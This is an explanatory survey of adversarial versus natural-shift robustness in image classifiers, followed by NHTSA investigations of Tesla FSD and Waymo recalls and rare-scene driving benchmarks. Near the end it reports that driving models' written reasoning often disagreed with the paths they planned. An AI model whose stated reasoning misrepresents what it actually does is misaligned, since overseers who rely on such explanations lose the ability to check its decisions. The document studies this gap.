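An attack needs a limit, because an attacker without one could simply swap the photograph for a different picture. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) calls the limit a threat model and defines it as a rule that gives, for each image *x*, the set of images the attacker may use in its place. Under the most common rule, the attacker may add any change δ whose size is at most ε. The adversarial risk of a model *f* is then

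$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(f(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, adversarial risk is the share of ordinary images that have at least one misclassified image within distance ε.

Researchers usually measure the size of δ in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ₂ size is the ordinary length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Attacks on ImageNet models typically have an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, so each colour value can change by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255.

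Tail risk involves no search for the worst case. If *T* is the set of rare inputs, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\mathbf{1}(x\in T)\,\mathbf{1}(f(x)\neq y)\right]=\sum_{k\ \text{rare}}\alpha_k\,\mathrm{err}_k$$

where α_k is how often rare kind *k* turns up and err_k is the model's error rate on it. A system that meets rare inputs 0.1% of the time and gets 20% of them wrong has a tail risk of 0.02%. The same system could have an adversarial risk near 100%, because an ordinary classifier has an error very close to almost every image.

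| | Adversarial perturbation | Rare natural input |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the input | An attacker searching for an error | Nobody |
| Distance from ordinary images | At most ε | Often very large |
| What a finite test can show | That an error exists, if the search finds one | An error rate with a known margin, given enough rare images |
| What a defence must know | Which changes the attacker can make | Which rare kinds exist, or which features carry over to them |

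Adversarial perturbations are typically much smaller than the differences between natural images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If we scale them to run from 0 to 1 and change each by 4/255, the ℓ₂ length of the change is about 6. A photograph of an overturned lorry differs from one of an upright lorry by far more than that, and so do many pairs of images that look alike to people. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to people but is a large change by these measures. A model could therefore be right everywhere within ε of every ordinary photograph and still fail on most rare ones.

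### Searching for the worst change

The usual attack is projected gradient descent. It starts from the photograph, or from a random point close to it, and calculates how the loss would change with each colour value. It then moves the values a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Adversarial training runs this attack during training and adjusts the model to label the altered images correctly.

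A search for adversarial perturbations can miss errors, so accuracy measured under attack can overstate the true figure but not understate it. Computing the true figure exactly is NP-hard, and in practice no known method can do it for large networks in a reasonable time. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, responded with a public leaderboard that runs the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, on every model. They also invite other researchers to submit attacks designed for a particular defence, in case developers build defences that work only against AutoAttack.

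With rare natural inputs, the test itself is simple and the hard part is collecting enough photographs.

### Errors in random noise and the nearest error

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that errors so close to ordinary photographs are unsurprising, given how many mistakes models make on photographs with random noise. They start with a simple case in which each colour value of a photograph has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ added to it. They also assume that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance *d* from the original photograph.

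Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single normal number with standard deviation σ. A noisy copy therefore crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−*d*/σ), where Φ is the area under the normal curve. If the model gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, then

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is at distance 0.23. The noise has a length of about σ√*n*, where *n* is the number of colour values. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39, so the nearest error is about 170 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the image would move each colour value by about 0.15 of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

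The distance to the nearest error grows only slowly as the error rate in noise falls. By the same formula, a distance of 0.5 would require an error rate of about 3 in 10 million, and a distance of 1 would require about 8 in 10²⁴.

The boundaries of real networks aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For each test image, they estimated the noise level at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, an ImageNet model labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so the distance to one wrong class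 can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the normal distribution, applies to decision boundaries of every shape. If a model misclassifies a share μ of an image's noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. No training method can therefore make a model resist small changes to noisy images while it still misclassifies a moderate share of them. The five models that Ford and colleagues compared with this limit were already close to it.

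Developers can also use this link to check a defence easily, by testing the defended model on noisy images. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that stronger attacks had already broken, such as compressing the image before classifying it. None did better than an undefended model on noisy images.

The mathematical argument connects attacks only to random noise, which is a synthetic shift. Noise spreads evenly in all directions around a photograph, whereas rare scenes lie far away in a few particular directions. Extending the argument to natural images requires a looser claim, that a model trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, however superficial. Some of these patterns fail when the scene changes, and others fail when an attacker edits the pixels.

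### Non-robust features and the cost of removing them

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues gave the best-known account of the patterns that attackers exploit. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Natural Jammers*, networks rely on non-robust features, which predict the label well but people cannot perceive. An attacker changes these features without visibly changing the object. Like spurious cues, these features help on images from the training source but stop helping when someone edits the pixels.

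If non-robust features help accuracy, a model that gives them up should become less accurate. Tsipras and colleagues made this argument in 2018 with a toy problem. Suppose the correct answer is +1 or −1, and a model can use one strong feature that is right 95% of the time and that an attacker cannot flip. It can also use 400 weak features, each equal to 0.2 times the correct answer plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is right 58% of the time, but the average of all 400 is right more than 99.99% of the time. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.4 can change the 0.2 to −0.2 in every weak feature, which makes the average almost always wrong. The best model under this attack ignores the weak features and is right 95% of the time.

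The loss of accuracy may be avoidable when the perturbations are small. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) used a simplified setting to compare the most accurate classifier with the one that best resists attacks. In the worst case, the gap in accuracy grew with the square of ε, the limit on the attacker's perturbation, so halving ε cut the gap to about a quarter. They note that practical training methods rarely get near this theoretical performance.

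*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much less accurate 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard are than ordinary models on unaltered images. The table gives the average difference in accuracy, first against an ordinary model of the same or a closely related design, then against the best ordinary model on record. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset and attack limit | Robust models | Compared with the same design | Compared with the best ordinary model |
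|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ of 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 points | −7.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 points | −12.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 points | −29.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points | −17.9 points |

Only two models beat the ordinary model of the same design, each by about 0.4 points. Bunzel's ImageNet scores for ordinary models come from an older training recipe, so the loss compared with a well-trained ordinary model today is probably larger than 8.5 points. The 30 ImageNet models kept an average accuracy of 46.7% under attack, a large gain for a developer who expects attacks. A developer who worries about rare photographs would want to know whether any of that gain carries over to such images.

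### Adversarially trained models on natural photographs

Robustness to adversarial attacks mostly does not carry over to newly collected photographs. Taori and colleagues studied 204 ImageNet models and found a correlation of −0.05 between effective robustness to attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of photographs.

Video frames were a partial exception. These tests score a model on whichever frame it handles worst among a given frame and the 20 around it. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another, meaning they did better than their ordinary accuracy predicted. This is to be expected, because neighbouring frames differ slightly and the test picks the worst of them, much as an attacker would. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate on the worst frames than ordinary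 ones, by 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second, because their robustness didn't make up for their lower ordinary accuracy.

The clearest success was on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings and other renditions, where one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. A likely reason is that paintings lack the fine texture of photographs, and adversarial training makes networks depend less on texture. *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders, 2020) cites a 2019 study by Zhang and Zhu for this effect of adversarial training.

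Adversarial training can make networks lose more accuracy when a photograph's background is misleading. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested 20 adversarially trained networks, made by training two sizes of ResNet against ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ attacks at five limits each. One test used ImageNet-9, which pastes objects from nine broad classes onto new backgrounds. When the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while a ResNet-50 trained against attacks with an ℓ₂ limit of 5 lost 18.9%. On Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto backgrounds, all ten networks trained against ℓ₂ attacks and six of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the background was wrong.

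Moayeri and colleagues explain why adversarial training pushes a model towards using the background by treating it as a game between the model and an attacker. In a linear model, an attacker with an ℓ₂ limit of ε can shift the output by ε times the length of the weight vector. If an object cue and a background cue normally carry the same signal, a model that puts a weight of 1 on the object lets the attacker shift the output by ε. A model that puts a weight of ½ on each cue gives the same answers on ordinary images, but its weight vector has length √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.71. The attacker can then shift the output by only 0.71ε, so adversarial training favours using both cues.

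An ℓ∞ attacker can cause a shift of up to ε times the sum of the weights. That sum is 1 for both models, so the background cue brings no benefit. The cue does help if its values are larger. If they are four times as large, a weight of ⅛ has the same effect as ½, so the weights add up to 0.625 and the possible shift is smaller. This fits the weaker and less consistent harm from ℓ∞ training in the experiments.

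The theory assumes that object and background are separate features, but networks rarely learn them separately. Moayeri and colleagues also divided each model's accuracy on ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet and found lower ratios for the adversarially trained models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ratio tends to be lower for any less accurate model, and adversarial training makes models less accurate. The experiments with swapped backgrounds are better evidence because they change only the background.

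Another of their experiments contradicts the idea that spurious cues make networks vulnerable to attacks. They tinted CIFAR-10 images reddish for half of the classes and greenish for the other half. Networks trained on images with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, provided that the test images had the same link.

### Corrupted images

Corrupted images fall between attacks and natural shifts because a program alters them without searching for the worst corruption. The standard benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog, changes in contrast and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five strengths each. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10.

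Early studies disagreed about whether adversarial training helps on these benchmarks. Ford and colleagues found that it improved average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but did badly on the fog and contrast corruptions. At the strongest contrast setting, the adversarially trained model scored 55.3% and the ordinary one 85.7%. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reported that ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C, with large losses on the same two corruptions.

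Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, traced part of the disagreement to the attack limit, ε. Earlier researchers had taken models trained to resist strong attacks and tested them on corruptions without adjusting ε. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 73.8% with the usual limit of 8/255, slightly below that of an ordinary network, and 82.7% with a limit of 1/255. The table shows their best setting for each method. ImageNet-100 contains every tenth ImageNet class.

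| Training of a ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ₂ | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

The gain of 8 to 9 points from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrinks to less than 1 point on the larger photographs of ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues also tried the simpler method of adding random noise to half of the training images. Accuracy on corrupted images reached 85.0%, higher than with either kind of adversarial training. Adding noise to every image gave only 80.5%, because the network became specialised to the exact amount of noise in training and did worse on images with less noise.

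A model's score on a corruption benchmark such as ImageNet-C may partly reflect how it handles the file format, which would affect all these comparisons. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images and tested it on the strongest noise setting. It scored 57% when their code added the noise directly to the images, but 10% on ImageNet-C's published files, which use JPEG compression, although people can hardly see the difference.

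Gulshad and colleagues tested whether training on ordinary distortions makes a network resist attacks. They used six computer-generated distortions, which they call natural perturbations: elastic stretching, waves, a large dot covering part of the image, noise, blur and faded colour. They set each distortion, and the attack, to a strength that lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 points, then trained networks on one kind of change and tested them on the others. Training on stretching, waves or the covering dot helped most against changes the network had not seen, including the attack. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images in four of five datasets and on the distorted images as well.

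Setting the strengths equal makes the comparison fair but the attack weak. Attacks at the usual limits can reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero, whereas this one lowered accuracy by 10 points. The result shows that varied distortions give some protection against mild attacks, but relying on them against a determined attacker would be a mistake.

### Evidence from newer models

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked 706 models on images from shifted datasets, and also with kinds of attack the models had not trained on. Robustness in these tests increased almost perfectly linearly with robustness to the usual attack on the original images. From this relationship, Li and colleagues predicted that existing methods are unlikely to make models highly robust to attacks under shift, then confirmed this in tests. Their results don't contradict the weak correlation that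 Taori and colleagues found, which was for unattacked shifted images.

*Natural Jammers* provides some support for a common cause. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the 50,000 unaltered ImageNet validation images. For a ResNet-50 and a version trained against attacks with an ℓ₂ limit of 1, the results were:

| Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Images | Share |
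|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9,787 | 19.6% |

Across 17 adversarially trained networks, including two vision transformers, 3% to 5% of images were in the third row. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to non-robust features that mislead the ordinary network on real photographs, even without an attacker. When they filtered out the fine detail in these images, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right.

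That figure is less impressive than it sounds because Zhang and colleagues picked images that the ordinary network had got wrong. Its accuracy on them started at 0%, so any change to the images could only raise it. The group is also unstable. After they cropped 2% from the edges of every image, 738 of the 2,140 images left the group and 873 others joined it. Networks with different designs had mostly different images in their groups. Many of these images are probably borderline cases whose classification a slight change can alter. The table also shows that adversarial training introduced more than two errors for each one it corrected.

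Synthetic corruptions can help predict which photographs a model will get wrong after a camera recaptures them from a screen or a print. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, tested this on a more varied set of 44 classifiers, including image-text and self-supervised models. For each image, they applied 18 synthetic corruptions and averaged the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The 20% of images with the lowest averages included 67% of the failures on mild screen recaptures and 45% of those on mild print recaptures. The 20% with the lowest model confidence on the originals included 58% and 36%, and a random 20% would include about 20%.

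A model's response to corruptions helps identify the images it will fail on under a real change of camera and medium. This is compatible with the result from Taori and colleagues, who asked whether corruptions could identify the more robust models.

Much of the older evidence applies only indirectly to the largest current models. Moayeri and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested adversarially trained ResNets and modestly sized transformers trained on ImageNet, so the increased reliance on backgrounds they found may not carry over to a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images. The account of non-robust features may not carry over fully either. Li, Wang, Guo and Wang argued in 2023 that these features are useful only in supervised training, whereas many large models learn from captions or from images alone. CLIP does show the separation between the two kinds of robustness.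 Training on web data gave it large gains on natural shifts, but *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* reports that it is not robust to synthetic ones.

### Which threats matter in use

How much a developer should care about small perturbations depends on what an attacker would do. Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by their goal, how much they know about the model, whether they or the defender move first, and which inputs they can submit. These inputs vary widely in the paper's examples.

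| What the attacker can submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A given image, with changes that no person could detect | They found no convincing example |
| A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks like a real input | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
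| Anything with the required content | An advertisement inside a spam image |
| Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Most research on defences studies a version of the setting in the first row, with a random photograph and a strict limit on how much the attacker can change it. Researchers often justify this with the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that such an attacker could more easily cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. Either method would work on every model and in any light, and would require no knowledge of machine learning. Cars also need to cope with signs that the wind has blown over. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a stop-sign classifier would be an improvement if it resisted invisible changes but did worse on real signs.

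The two problems overlap in the other rows of the table. An attacker who can submit any realistic image doesn't need to alter pixels, because a rare natural photograph that the model misclassifies will work. ImageNet-A is the result of this kind of search, since it includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. An attacker can submit the same photograph every time, however rare it is, so reducing errors on rare inputs also makes these attacks harder.

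In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue that attacks on CIFAR-10 with the standard limit of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors can spot the altered images almost perfectly. This is a fair objection to using the RobustBench leaderboard as a guide to practical safety, but it holds only if the attacker ignores the detector. Gilmer and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner broke many detectors with attacks designed to evade them.

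By 2019 several research groups were recommending broader tests. That August, in the post *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), OpenAI introduced Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), a score that rates a model against a kind of attack not used in its training, and recommended testing on a more diverse range of such attacks. In the paper of the same name, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) added four new attacks and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks not used in training.

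Ford and colleagues asked researchers who publish defences to report results on ImageNet-C as well as on attacks. Corruption tests are much easier to run correctly than attacks, and they had revealed losses on fog and contrast that a test with small perturbations would have missed. In 2020, Taori and colleagues recommended that researchers also test robust models on natural shifts in photographs and take ordinary accuracy into account when comparing them. They warned against using their results as a reason to stop studying perturbations, which remain a security problem wherever someone has both a motive to fool the model and control over its input.

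## Rare conditions in deployed driving and medical systems

In a car or a clinic, a vision model is one part of a larger system, and a failure on a rare input can start in any part of it. The camera may not capture the hazard clearly enough for any software to find it. The model may mistake a clearly visible hazard for something harmless. Or the system may recognise the hazard and still take the wrong action. These failures need different fixes, so training on more pictures of floods won't help a car that already recognises a flooded lane but drives into it.

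Much of the evidence about cars comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates defects and publishes the recall reports that companies must file. These records cover only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so they show how a system can fail but rarely how often it does.

### Tesla: cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's cars used a forward-facing radar as well as cameras until 2021, when Tesla began switching to cameras alone. Radar measures distance with radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much better than light does.

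In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four reported crashes in poor visibility. It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The analysis covers every Tesla model equipped with FSD, an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The death occurred in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. According to CBT News, a Tesla in FSD mode struck a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her car after a rear-end collision, and the Tesla's driver was struggling with sun glare.

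The investigation is mainly about Tesla's degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when something such as low sun or dust is impairing the cameras and warn the driver. Tesla introduced the system when it stopped using radar. The company began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA.

At 65 miles an hour, this feature has to warn the driver at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach an obstacle. The car covers about 29 metres every second at that speed, and it needs about 104 metres to stop if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the impairment, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD had lost track of the vehicle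 ahead or never detected it.

The system failed to detect a vehicle, and it also failed to detect that its cameras were no longer reliable. The second failure matters more in a supervised system, because the driver is there to handle what the cameras miss. Without a warning, the driver may not realise that FSD is having trouble, particularly if the road is still visible through the windscreen.

The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how far FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust.

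### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

NHTSA requested some of the missing figures in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 questions. It asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, and for the distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how much time passes between an obscured area coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert and the handover to the driver.

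In several questions, NHTSA treats the detector as a classifier, asking for the sizes of its training and test sets, the number of examples showing fog, glare or dust, its threshold, and its counts of correct and incorrect warnings. NHTSA also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether those changes led the system to miss more real cases.

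Suppose a car's detector scores loss of visibility from 0 (clear) to 1 (blind) and warns the driver above 0.5. In a fog bank where the score rises by 0.1 per second, raising the threshold to 0.8 would delay the warning by three seconds, or 87 metres at 65 miles an hour. Drivers would see fewer unnecessary alerts on hazy mornings, but the warning in thick fog could come too late.

Drivers can also miss an alert that arrives on time. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked for any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to notice the message and respond.

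NHTSA also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video saying that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla wrote that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare".

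That is about 206 million miles a day, enough to pass RAND's 275 million in under a day and a half. But the claim covers the whole fleet, including cars driven by people. The miles also help only if the company finds the rare scenes in its data, labels them correctly and trains a model that learns from them. Tesla's admission that it couldn't consistently identify crashes with FSD engaged suggests that even the first step is difficult.

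### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Part of Tesla's defence is that it has fixed the problem with glare. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said it had developed "direct photon counting", which it described as eliminating the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim and for a list of the cars that have the feature. Tesla's own analysis of the nine crashes concluded that the updated degradation detection system might have affected only three of them if the cars had had it.

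The other part is an argument against radar. Musk wrote to the editor of the news site Electrek that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but that no such radar existed at the time. He argued that ordinary radar adds more noise than information, so cameras alone are safer (Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026)). Electrek replies that high-resolution radar has been widely available for years.

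Musk's argument could be right on average and still be wrong in fog. Ordinary car radar locates objects only roughly, and echoes from bridges or signs can make a car brake unnecessarily. Cars drive nearly all their miles in clear weather, where a good camera system might gain little from radar and lose something to its false alarms. In dense fog, the camera provides almost no information, so even a crude radar echo from a stopped car would be valuable. A comparison over all miles would hardly show this difference, so the relevant comparison is between the two designs in the conditions of the nine crashes.

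Tesla may have made such a comparison. In the earlier phase of the investigation, it gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and in the July letter NHTSA asks for the communications and test records behind it. Electrek infers that the document shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess, but the document is not public and its title is weak evidence. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of Tesla's answers, including its answer to this request, from 12 August to 23 September. Tesla has also asked NHTSA to keep earlier material confidential, including a presentation on photon counting.

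An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, an overview from October 2026, still treats the investigation as open. It also describes a crash on 13 October in Fairfield, California, in which a Tesla drove through a motorway closure marked with cones and flares and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said they had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed this. The car's logs might show whether the system was running and whether it detected the closure and that the driver was asleep.

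Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to some customers in November. According to its release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), a new vision network was trained on millions of internet videos to improve generalisation, and it produced a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. This approach worked for CLIP, and it may well help FSD recognise unusual objects. But the 25-fold figure is an average, so it would barely change if the system improved everywhere except in glare. Wider training data also can't restore detail that glare kept the camera from recording.

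### Waymo: detecting a hazard and driving on

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over, but they carry radar and laser sensors as well as cameras, so losing one type of sensor is less serious. Most of the failures in the company's recent recalls occurred after the car had detected something.

The clearest examples involve school buses. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its arm, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars. In one, the car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road, as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

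NHTSA opened an inquiry, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled the software, which Carscoops reported was in 3,067 vehicles. The company had already released an update by then. The district told NHTSA that five incidents occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to resolve the problem (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). This supports Koopman's warning that a fix for one failure may not cover similar ones. A stopped bus can be ahead of the car, across the road or at a junction, with children on either side, and a rule that works in one arrangement may not work in another.

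The flood recall of May 2026 also concerned what the car decides to do after detecting a hazard. According to Transport Topics (2026), an empty robotaxi in San Antonio slowed at a flooded section of road on 20 April, then drove into the water. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that on faster roads the car might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

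The car's perception was not necessarily perfect, since water hides the road surface and its depth is hard to judge from above. The software had recognised a lane that might be impassable, and a cautious driver would stop because of that uncertainty. A car that only slows down is acting as if the water were probably shallow. While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it limited the cars' access to faster roads where flash floods might occur.

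In its freeway recall of June 2026, Waymo described both kinds of failure. Its cars could enter construction zones and drive at speed because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both, according to the notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. In Phoenix, cars drove past signs about closed ramps in one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A passenger in one said it accelerated to 70 miles an hour in the closed lane. The next day Waymo took its cars off freeways (The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*). The recall covered 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction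 Zones*, 2026).

Twelve of these 13 incidents happened on two days. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, but every car in a robotaxi fleet runs the same software, so a single confusing layout can cause errors in one car after another. The rarity of a scene is therefore less reassuring than it is usually taken to be, because much of the fleet may encounter it on one evening even if it is rare over a year of driving.

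In November 2026 Waymo recalled its software again, over closed lanes and police hand signals. Both situations resemble Koopman's example of the worker holding a stop sign.

### How a good average and tail failures coexist

Waymo's overall safety record is strong. When it announced the school bus recall, the company said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, studied 56.7 million driverless miles and reported 92% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The two figures agree, since 8% is about a twelfth.

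The company's involvement is a reason for caution about the exact figure, but the recalls don't contradict it. Human drivers cause many crashes by speeding, drinking, looking at a phone or falling asleep, and a robotaxi does none of these. Suppose that over some distance human drivers have 100 injury crashes, 98 in ordinary traffic and 2 at floods, closures and school buses. Over the same distance, a robotaxi fleet has 5 in ordinary traffic and 8 in the unusual places. The fleet has 87% fewer injury crashes overall but four times as many in the unusual places. A passenger choosing a taxi would need the overall figure, while an engineer deciding what to fix would need the one for unusual places.

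Injury statistics also leave out most of the failures in the recalls. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so it could keep doing this for many thousands of miles without changing the company's injury record. Traffic violations and near misses are therefore more useful than injuries for finding rare failures early, though they are harder to convert into a measure of harm.

A better average also doesn't excuse a particular defect. The comparison with human drivers helps people decide whether robotaxis should be on the road at all. Once they are, the software can learn to stop for school buses or its designers can build that in, but the 92% figure doesn't measure whether either has happened.

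### Benchmarks that separate perception from decisions

Recall reports describe failures after they happen, and finding exactly where each one began requires the company's own logs. Researchers have built tests of rare road scenes that try to identify the faulty stage directly.

*KITScenes LongTail*, which appeared in March 2026, does this for models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. It reports that the models often did not act on their stated reasoning. A model might write that a worker is directing traffic to the left, then plan a path straight ahead. An evaluator who read only the text would conclude that the model had handled the scene correctly, while one who looked only at the path might conclude that it had missed the worker. Comparing the two shows that the model may have had the relevant information but not used it.

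That explanation is uncertain because written reasoning doesn't reliably show how a network reached its output. The model may use different parts of its computation to produce a plausible description and a driving path. A mismatch between the two still shows that the description can't serve as a safety check, since a company could approve its driving model's explanation of each decision and still have cars that drive into floods.

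*Fail2Drive* compares learned drivers, which rely on sensor data, with a planner that is given the true state of the scene, including the position of every object. If the planner handles a situation and the learned driver doesn't, the situation was drivable and the failure comes from the learned system.

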